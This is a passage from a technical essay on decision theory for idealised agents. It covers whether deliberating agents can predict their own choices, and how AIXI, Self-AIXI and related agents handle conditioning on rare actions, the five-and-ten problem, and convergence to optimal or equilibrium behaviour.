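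He also objects that Levi's diner accepts a package, buying the bet and ordering red, which doesn't show what she would pay for the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi replies that the diner can have no such doubt, because both parts of the package are under her control. If they weren't, she would be predicting her order rather than choosing it.

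Hájek questions whether even a perfectly rational diner would be certain of her order. She may know that she will choose the better wine without knowing which one is better. Finding out takes time, and until she finishes she can give each wine a probability. If she were so rational that she saw the answer at once, she would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek adds that being certain that you won't do something is different from being unable to do it. A diner in a restaurant that serves shots of petrol may be certain that she won't order one, but she is still able to.

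The strong thesis also has awkward consequences for other beliefs. A person who thinks at noon that she has an even chance of ordering red must lose that probability when she picks up the menu, although she has learned nothing new. Hájek points out that she must also give up probabilities for anything she takes to be linked to her choice. In the cat parasite example, the probability of infection is 0.429 for an agent that pets a cat and 0.034 for one that does not. An agent with these beliefs that also gives infection an overall probability of 0.2 has already fixed the probability that it will pet the cat:

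$$P(\text{pet}) = \frac{0.2 - 0.034}{0.429 - 0.034} \approx 0.42.$$

So if the agent may not have a probability for petting the cat, it may not have one for being infected either. Hájek notes that defenders of the thesis can accept this, but the gaps in a person's beliefs are then much larger than they first seem.

A deliberating person may even have better evidence about the choice than anyone else. Hájek draws on James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that a person's own will overrides the evidence an onlooker would use. A friend can predict the diner's order only from what the diner and people like her have ordered before, but the diner also knows which way she is leaning.

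Against Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no role, Rabinowicz suggests that people can save effort by giving less thought to options they are unlikely to take. The probabilities may also explain why some decisions are hard to settle. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city Death expects the traveller to choose. Suppose Death is right nine times in ten. If the traveller thinks there is a 0.8 chance of going to Damascus, the probability that Death is there is

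$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

so Aleppo looks safer. But as the traveller leans towards Aleppo, it becomes the more dangerous city. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of such adjustments, in which a person raises the probability of whichever options currently look better than average. In this case they can come to rest at one half. Hoang's predictor, who moves the prize away from any box the agent thinks it is too likely to open, leaves no resting point.

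Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. Liu and Price defend it by appealing to transparency. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, a diner asked what she will order thinks about the wines, and her answer is a decision, not a forecast. Katia Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and a deep puzzle that every agent faces. She takes the thesis to concern whether people can rationally use evidence about what they are likely to do, so it covers using the probabilities as well as having them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that if an agent is free to choose, no onlooker can always predict its action, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it never chooses at random.

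### Where AIXI stands

Wyeth applies the thesis to AIXI, saying that its deliberation crowds out prediction because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them. Levi thinks the thesis counts against both the standard form of evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, insofar as the two conflict. His argument permits theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given each option, so it also permits AIXI, whose mixture supplies those probabilities.

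AIXI goes further than Levi requires, because it does not predict its later choices either. Self-AIXI, which does predict them, is closer to Levi's position. Self-AIXI also assigns a probability to its present action, but it doesn't use that probability to evaluate the action.

Joint AIXI conflicts with the strong thesis, but the betting arguments are only weak objections to Joint AIXI because its mixture gives every action a definite probability, whether or not anyone could measure that probability with a bet. Rabinowicz notes that an evidential agent could do without probabilities for its own actions by taking the probabilities of outcomes given each action as basic.

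However, such an agent would have to be careful about what else it believed. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it believes that the predictor correctly foresees 99 per cent of choices of each kind, and also that 99 per cent of predictions of each kind come true. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes one box and $q$ the probability that the predictor expects it to. Then

$$q = 0.99p + 0.01(1-p), \qquad p = 0.99q + 0.01(1-q),$$

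and the only solution is $p = q = 0.5$. The agent has committed itself to an even chance of taking one box before it has started to deliberate. Levi concludes that problems described in this way are not proper decision problems.

### An agent that knows its own program

Levi's diner becomes certain of her order because she knows what she prefers. A machine could become certain of its next action by reading its own program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Only one action follows from the agent's program, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world gives every other action a probability of zero. For any such action $b$ and any percept $e$,

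$$P(e \mid b) = \frac{P(e, b)}{P(b)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The agent has no rating for $b$, so it cannot judge $b$ to be better or worse than the action it will take.

Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent's model gives every action a positive probability in every hidden state. Otherwise, the agent could not deliberate about actions with zero probability. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the model wrong in one respect, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

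Soares and Fallenstein think that adding uncertainty in this way is not enough. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. The agent can condition on taking the best action, but under that condition cosmic rays have hit it, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. It might therefore judge the poor action to be better, because it counts the cost of the reset against the best action even though the cosmic rays cause that cost.

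A causal agent has neither problem, because the do-operator discards both the action's probability and its causes. Soares and Fallenstein object that the operator needs a causal graph in which the action is a single node. An accurate description of a machine would contain transistors, and it is not obvious which of them make up "the agent's action". AIXI avoids this difficulty because its action tape defines in advance what counts as an action.

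### A rare action as a sign of damage

An example shows how large the effect of conditioning can be. A robot at a disaster site chooses each morning between its usual route, $a$, and a shortcut, $b$. When it is working normally, it earns 5 on route $a$ and 10 on route $b$. Each night, radiation has a 0.001 probability of damaging its processor. A damaged robot picks a route at random and earns 1 either way, and engineers repair it that evening. According to the robot's model of itself, when it is working normally it takes $b$ on only one morning in a million.

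If the robot conditions on taking $b$, the probability of damage becomes

$$P(\text{fault} \mid b) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.998.$$

| Agent | Probability of a fault if it takes $a$ | Probability of a fault if it takes $b$ | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its action | 0.0005 | 0.998 | 5.00 | 1.02 |
| AIXI | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 | 9.99 |

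The robot takes route $a$, although $b$ would have earned it twice as much. It judges $b$ almost entirely by what happens when it is damaged.

The figure of 0.998 is correct for an engineer who shares the robot's model and sees it set off along $b$. The robot's mistake is to use that figure to make its choice. It rejects $b$ because taking $b$ would be a sign of damage, and taking $b$ is a sign of damage because a working robot rejects it. Experience does not correct this mistake, because the robot ends up on $b$ only when it is damaged, about once in 2,000 days, and earns 1 each time. On all other days, it behaves as its model predicted.

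AIXI's weights stay at 0.999 and 0.001 whichever route it considers, so it values $b$ at 9.99, takes it on the first day and most likely earns 10. But a robot that finds itself taking a route it had strong reasons to avoid may be faulty and should call for repairs, and AIXI could not draw that conclusion from its action alone.

The other robot would choose $b$ if its model gave $b$ a probability of more than 1 in 2,500 in normal operation. Its designers could arrange this by making it take $b$ at random on 1 per cent of normal mornings. The probability of damage given $b$ would then be about 0.05, and the value of $b$ would be 9.57. In part of his analysis of self-reflective AIXI, Wyeth similarly assumes that every action has at least a fixed chance of occurring at each step. The agent's predictions for all its actions then become accurate in the long run. This randomness helps because it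 is unrelated to damage, whereas the cosmic rays caused both the rare action and the harm. But the agent must sometimes take every action open to it, including dangerous ones.

### Probabilities close to zero

Even without random actions, Joint AIXI could condition on any action without dividing by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. For any such history, the mixture includes a program that prints it and has positive weight. Wyeth gives this answer for the version with a reflective oracle, while discussing what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became certain of its future decisions. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero, and says that nobody has yet fully specified the problem.

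Part of the difficulty is that conditioning on an action depends on the ratio between the probabilities that different hypotheses give it, however small those probabilities are. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives $b$ a probability of $10^{-12}$ while the other gives it $10^{-9}$. Action $b$ is practically impossible under both, but when the agent considers taking it, the second hypothesis receives 99.9 per cent of the weight. The agent's evaluation of $b$ then depends on which hypothesis gave it the slightly higher probability, and since the agent has never taken $b$, it has little experience to check that evaluation against.

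The usual convergence theorems do not fill this gap. Two probability distributions can differ by at most a billionth on every event and still differ completely on what would follow an action whose probability is a billionth. For example, a high reward may always follow the action under one distribution and a low reward under the other. An agent that keeps taking $a$ can learn to predict its own future almost perfectly without learning which distribution is right about the unlikely action.

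### The five-and-ten problem

The same difficulty affects agents that use proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". It acts on the first such proof it finds, taking the bill with the larger payoff in the proved statement. The agent may take the five, even though this should be an easy decision.

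In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent will not take the ten, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". An agent that finds a proof of $S$ first will take the five, which makes $S$ true. The proof contains no mistake, even though the agent could have taken the ten.

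Such proofs can exist because of Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", then it can prove $S$. Suppose the agent's search would find any proof of $S$ before a proof of the sensible answer. The agent can then prove that if $S$ is provable, it will take the five, and $S$ will be true. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is provable, so the agent takes the five.

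Soares and Fallenstein describe a closely related failure in a proof-based form of updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses a policy by working out what would follow logically if the agent's program selected it. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that provably leads to each one, and returns the first policy it finds.

Suppose somebody uses the algorithm to find the best policy for a program that always prints "Low". The outcomes are worth 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The program never prints "Med", so Peano arithmetic proves that if it prints "Med", the outcome is worth 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

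UDT does not make this mistake about its own policies. If it could prove that it will not select Med, it could also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. It would then select Med and contradict the first proof, unless it had already found another policy that secures the best outcome. In the problem with the two bills, it would first look for a way to get $10, find the obvious proof and take the ten. The other agent fails because a proof that an option is bad stops it from taking that option, which is enough to make the proof valid. UDT acts only on proofs that an option is good, so it takes the option the proof describes.

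This solution is limited because the algorithm needs a hypothetical device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it can find the best policy only if there is a proof of what that policy achieves. Such a proof may not exist in a world that involves chance. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version for such worlds would have to condition on its own program selecting a given policy, which could bring back the problem of events with probability zero.

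### What a deterministic agent could have done

Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means to say that the program could have printed "High", and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on free will suggest an answer. He takes the compatibilist view that free choice is consistent with determinism. On his reading, an action is possible for an agent if the agent considers it while searching for the best action. By this standard, the rock could not have chosen High because it does not search, and UDT could have chosen any policy on its list. AIXI could have pulled lever L in the earlier example because L is a branch of its expectimax tree, even though its definition determines that it pulls R.

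Yudkowsky regards an agent's deliberation as part of the physical process that determines its action. The agent would have acted differently if it had reached a different conclusion, so its deliberation affects the action even when an onlooker predicts it correctly. This explains how a deterministic machine can have options without its choices coming from outside physics. Hájek likewise holds that an agent may be able to do something it is certain not to do.

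Soares and Fallenstein separate the question of which actions are available to an agent from the question of what would happen if it took each one. Yudkowsky's reading of "could" answers only the first. The robot at the disaster site considers the shortcut, and the agent at the table considers the $10 bill, so both could have taken the better option in his sense. Both reject it because of a bad estimate of what would follow, which his reading does not correct.

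The reading also makes an agent's options depend on how it searches. A chess program that took Rabinowicz's suggestion about unlikely options to the extreme might discard a winning move without examining it. The program could not, in Yudkowsky's sense, have played the move, although the rules allowed it and a slightly longer search would have found it.

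## Whether self-predicting agents can be shown to choose well

A self-predicting agent may reject a good plan because it doubts it will carry the plan out. Wyeth illustrates the problem with "sink or swim", an example that a researcher who writes as Diffractor suggested. An agent lives on one island and would rather live on another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

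Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. The best policy is to jump in and swim. AIXI does this because it assumes that it will choose well at every later step, and so values jumping at 1.

Self-AIXI maximises only over its present action and predicts its later ones, so it may stay out of the water even when jumping in would be better. If it gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming once it is in the water, it values jumping at 0.4 and staying at 0.5. Once in the water, it would in fact compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and would swim, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

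The agent can make this mistake even if its real policy is among its hypotheses. Suppose its policy mixture $\zeta$ contains two policies that always stay on the island. One, with weight 0.4, would swim if it ever found itself in the water, and the other, with weight 0.6, would sink. The first is the agent's real policy, but both predict that the agent will stay on the island, so their weights never change. The agent correctly predicts everything it does, and by its own estimates no other action is better.

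AIXI can similarly miss a reward to avoid a possible trap in its environment. Here, the agent predicts danger only from its own future choice.

### The convergence theorem for Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their main theorem concerns an agent with an infinite lifetime, a discount factor $\gamma$ and values between 0 and 1. For every environment $\mu$ in the agent's class,

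$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\bigl[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\bigr] \to 0.$$

Here $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy, and the average is over the histories that arise when it acts in $\mu$. The bracket is the expected reward, under the environment mixture $\xi$, that Self-AIXI loses by not planning perfectly from that point on, so the comparison is with AIXI rather than the best possible behaviour in $\mu$. A further theorem compares the rewards the two agents would earn in $\mu$ itself, but it assumes that $\xi$ also learns to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy.

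The first step of the proof concerns changes to a single action. If the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own, $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions. Self-AIXI always takes the action that looks best given $\zeta$'s predictions of its later actions. Once $\zeta$ predicts these choices well, changing only the next action can improve on the predicted behaviour by at most a small amount $\beta$, which shrinks to zero.

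The proof must then extend this result to whole plans. The swimmer shows that the extension can fail, since jumping is a good idea only in combination with swimming. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition that Wyeth calls "reasonable off-policy". To state it, let

$$\Delta(h) = V^{*}_{\xi}(h) - V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)$$

be the shortfall after history $h$: the value of playing perfectly from there, minus the value of doing what the agent predicts it will do. The assumption is that, from some step on,

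$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Bigr] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(hae)\bigr], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The left side uses the next action that leads to the largest expected shortfall, and the right side uses the action the agent takes. The agent must therefore not expect to choose much worse after an action it would reject than after one it would take. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected shortfall on the left may be at most about 11 per cent larger than the one on the right.

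This assumption completes the proof. The present shortfall is at most $\beta$ plus $\gamma$ times the next one, and the assumption limits how much the next one can grow. If $D$ is the largest average shortfall from then on,

$$D \le \beta + \gamma(1+\alpha)D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $D$ is at most about 18 times $\beta$, so it goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

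Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. They also compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. These results suggest that self-prediction can work in practice, but tests of approximations in five environments are little evidence that a universal agent satisfies the condition.

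### How close the assumption is to the conclusion

Wyeth objects that the condition is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his view, it amounts to knowing that the agent will swim if it jumps, although it has never jumped.

The island example supports his claim. Suppose each step on the first island gives a reward of 0.5, the jump gives 0, and every step after the jump gives 1 if the agent swims and 0 if it sinks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth 0.5 and jumping then swimming is worth 0.9, so the shortfall on the island is 0.4. In the water, perfect play is worth 1 and the agent expects 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.6, which is 50 per cent larger. The condition allows an increase of at most 11 per cent.

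Now suppose the agent's estimated chance of swimming is $p$ instead of 0.4. The shortfall in the water is $1-p$, so the condition requires $0.9(1-p) < 0.4$, which means $p$ must be above 0.556. The agent prefers jumping to staying when $0.9p > 0.5$, which gives the same threshold. In this example, the condition therefore holds exactly when the agent's estimate of its own swimming is high enough for it to prefer jumping.

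Meulemans and colleagues adapt the condition to agents with a joint mixture $\xi_J$ over actions and percepts. Their version, which they call "sensibly off-policy", requires that from some step on

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_e \xi_J(e \mid ha)\bigl(V^{*}_{\xi_J} - V_{\xi_J}\bigr)(hae)\Bigr] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(V^{*}_{\xi_J} - V_{\xi_J}\bigr)(hae)\bigr],$$

with $\alpha$ positive and below $1/\gamma - 1$. Here $V_{\xi_J}$ is the value of continuing as the mixture predicts. They report that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which cover all programs and favour short ones. That counts heavily against relying on it for universal agents, though for other classes it remains an open problem to prove that it holds.

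### Planning further ahead

An agent can reduce its self-doubt by planning more steps before it starts predicting its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that maximise over their next $k$ actions and predict the rest.

Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of making each one. Ignoring discounting, an agent that plans only the jump expects to complete the crossing with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so it stays put. An agent that plans five steps chooses the jump and the first four strokes itself. It relies on its predictions for only the last six strokes, which gives it a 0.53 chance of arriving, so it jumps. But a crossing of 100 strokes would need 95 planned steps for the same chance.

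No fixed $k$ is therefore enough for every crossing. Meulemans and colleagues prove, without assuming the off-policy condition, that agents whose planning horizon keeps growing converge to choices that are nearly optimal by their own beliefs. Such agents gradually return to the exhaustive planning that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

### Wyeth's self-trust theorem

In 2025, Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with one about the agent's confidence in its own future behaviour. His theorem concerns self-reflective AIXI, with joint mixture $\xi_J$, in a deterministic environment $\mu$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is supposed to be a $\delta > 0$ such that, if

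$$\xi_J \ge (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S},$$

the agent's policy $\pi_S$ earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in $\mu$. The expression $\mu^{\pi_S}$ is the distribution of histories that the agent's real policy produces in the real environment. An agent that was nearly certain it would go on choosing as it does now would then be nearly optimal. Because it would not be completely certain, it could still learn that something was interfering with its actions.

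The idea comes from the case where the agent knows its environment and also knows what it would do after every history, including those it never reaches. The swimmer would then know that it would swim, so it would jump. More generally, if the agent takes the best single action after every history, given what it will actually do later, no finite series of changes can improve its policy. The last change would not help, so one can drop it, then the one before it, and so on. Discounting makes anything after a long enough series negligible.

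Wyeth later added a note that the theorem "is currently broken". The first lemma in the proof is meant to show that the agent never badly underestimates an action. It expands an action's value into a chain of best choices at later steps. Wyeth marks this expansion as the error because the agent can underestimate off-policy actions. If the agent underestimates the best action, it will not choose that action, and the chain no longer gives the best attainable value.

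The self-trust condition can't prevent such underestimates, because it constrains only histories that the agent's policy produces. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the true hypothesis about itself and its world, in which it stays on the island. It gives the other 0.01 to a hypothesis in which it jumps and then has only a 0.01 chance of swimming. The condition holds with $\delta = 0.01$. But when the agent considers jumping, it rules out the true hypothesis, which gives jumping a probability of zero. Only the other hypothesis remains, so the agent values jumping at about 0.01 and stays put. A smaller $\delta$ would not help, because the agent rules out the true hypothesis whatever its weight. The robot that treated a rare route as a sign of damage made the same kind of error.

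Self-AIXI would avoid this error if it kept its policy weights fixed while comparing actions. It would then still give a weight of 0.99 to a policy that swims, so it would jump. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair his theorem, but he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

### Acting at random

Kim and Lee replace the off-policy condition with random exploration. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), is model-free, meaning it has no model of its environment. It predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps directly from the history and a candidate action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but picks one at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. Its predictions depend on what it will do later, so AIQI also predicts the results of its own behaviour.

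AIQI learns from the totals that followed its earlier actions, each rounded to one of $M$ levels. Each total becomes available only after $H$ steps, so AIQI inserts the rounded values into its history at intervals of $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. It uses $N$ predictors in rotation, so one is available at every step. Each predictor is a mixture of hypotheses about the totals and updates the hypotheses' weights by Bayes' rule.

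For any $\varepsilon > 0$, Kim and Lee prove that suitable settings give

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ in the class, where $\pi$ is AIQI's policy. In the long run, the agent's value stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable from its current position. The comparison is with the best policy for the true environment, so the standard is higher than matching AIXI. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, meets this standard for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4.

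The theorem requires the random actions to continue forever, at a rate of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can act randomly on at most one step in a thousand. The other settings could then be $H = 66$, $M = 1{,}000$ and $N = 104$.

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the hypotheses must include the true distribution of the totals that AIQI's own policy produces in each environment. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, as long as a machine with the oracle can also compute the environment's probabilities.

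Random actions make the agent's predictions accurate even for plans it would normally reject. With two actions, each has probability at least $\tau/2$ at every step, so any series of $L$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/2)^L$. If the agent's predictions after such a series stayed wrong, its predictions of its overall behaviour would also stay wrong, by an amount proportional to that probability, and on-policy convergence rules this out. The proof needs only a finite $L$ because discounting makes later rewards negligible.

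The guarantee may take an extremely long time to have any effect. In the numerical example, the proof has to cover sequences of about 38 actions, and one may have a probability as low as $0.0005^{38}$, or about $10^{-125}$. The theorem gives no estimate of how long the agent needs.

### What the proof establishes for Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI, but change the agent so that it also acts at random with probability $\tau$. They claim near-optimality without ad hoc assumptions, though they do assume that the environment class contains the true environment and the policy class contains the modified agent's policy. The remaining gap $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$, so it does not vanish while $\tau$ stays fixed. The result does not cover the original Self-AIXI, which could stay on its island forever even if the policy class contains its own policy.

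The modified agent would discover that it can swim. Suppose it gets a new chance to cross every day, and returns each night if it survives. With $\tau = 0.001$, it jumps by accident about once in 2,000 days. It then almost certainly swims, which nearly rules out the policy that would sink. The next day it jumps on purpose.

But each crossing now carries a 0.0005 chance that a random action makes the agent sink, so it has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 2,000 crossings. A drowned agent still counts as optimal, just like an agent caught in a trap. Catt and colleagues chose AIXI's performance as their standard partly because, according to a 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Catt and Hutter, asymptotically optimal agents die with certainty.

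AIQI can also fail to learn optimal behaviour from another policy's history in cases where AIXI would succeed, as Kim and Lee prove. For example, if a tutor always jumps into the water and then sinks, AIQI learns that low rewards follow a jump, but AIXI could learn from the same record how the water responds to each action, and plan to swim.

### What convergence to an equilibrium guarantees

Meulemans and colleagues' main result for agents that plan a fixed number of steps is that groups of them become increasingly likely over time to be in an approximate subjective equilibrium. The result assumes the off-policy condition, a grain of truth and some further requirements on the mixtures. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly accurate about what will actually happen.

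The agents' beliefs may still be wrong about actions they never take. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, can form a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, the swimmer that stays on its island because it expects to drown is in a subjective equilibrium. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore guarantees accurate predictions along the path the agents take, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum reward.

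In a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agents' choices can depend heavily on their prior. Each agent cares only about the current round, and this time it does not know that its opponent is a copy. It starts with a probability $\alpha$ that it faces a copy, and otherwise assumes that its opponent's policy was drawn independently from a range of policies. It cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

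If $\alpha$ is below one half, both start by defecting. Their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. Suppose an independently drawn policy has a 0.2 chance of defecting forever against a defector. While both agents defect, the probability of facing a copy rises towards

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 0.2(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit is 0.68, so the agents eventually switch permanently to cooperation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is only 0.36, and they defect forever. Both pairs converge to subjective equilibria, but the cooperating agents each end up earning 2 points per round, while the defecting agents each earn only 1.

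Kim and Lee obtain a stronger guarantee for groups of AIQI agents, because exploration corrects false beliefs about actions the agents would otherwise never take. These agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best reply to the policies the others actually follow. But a best reply is the best policy when the other players' policies stay fixed, so for agents that care almost entirely about the current round, the equilibrium is mutual defection.

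### Trusting or doubting one's later choices

Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off in how far an agent trusts itself. A designer could get the swimmer off its island by making it plan every later action, as AIXI does. But an agent that assumes it will act as planned can't foresee that something will corrupt its later actions, which is why AIXI keeps returning to the radioactive room.

Suppose the swimmer is a robot, and seawater may leak into its computer. If water leaks in, the robot sinks 60 per cent of the time, whatever it chooses.

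| The robot's view of its later choices | Reward if its computer stays dry | Expected reward if seawater gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it will swim, so it jumps | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming, so it stays | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the probability of a leak is $c$, jumping is worth $1 - 0.6c$. This is more than 0.5 when $c$ is below five sixths, so trust is the better choice unless a leak is very likely.

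The two robots also differ in what they can learn. Suppose the leak is real, and somebody rescues the robot whenever it sinks and returns it to the first island. The trusting robot keeps jumping and earns 0.4 on average, but its estimate stays at 1. The doubting robot would learn from jumping, but it never jumps, so it would miss the better island forever if its computer were watertight.

Random actions would give the doubting robot the experience it lacks, but might drown it. Faults that corrupt its actions can sometimes provide the same experience, since a robot occasionally thrown into the water can discover that it swims. Wyeth shows that self-reflective AIXI's choices become nearly optimal in the limit when such corruption gives every action a fixed minimum probability.

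Hardened AIXI avoids part of the trade-off because it assumes that it will make the later choices it plans, but not that its body will carry them out. It would jump into the water and then learn that it often sinks when it chooses to swim.
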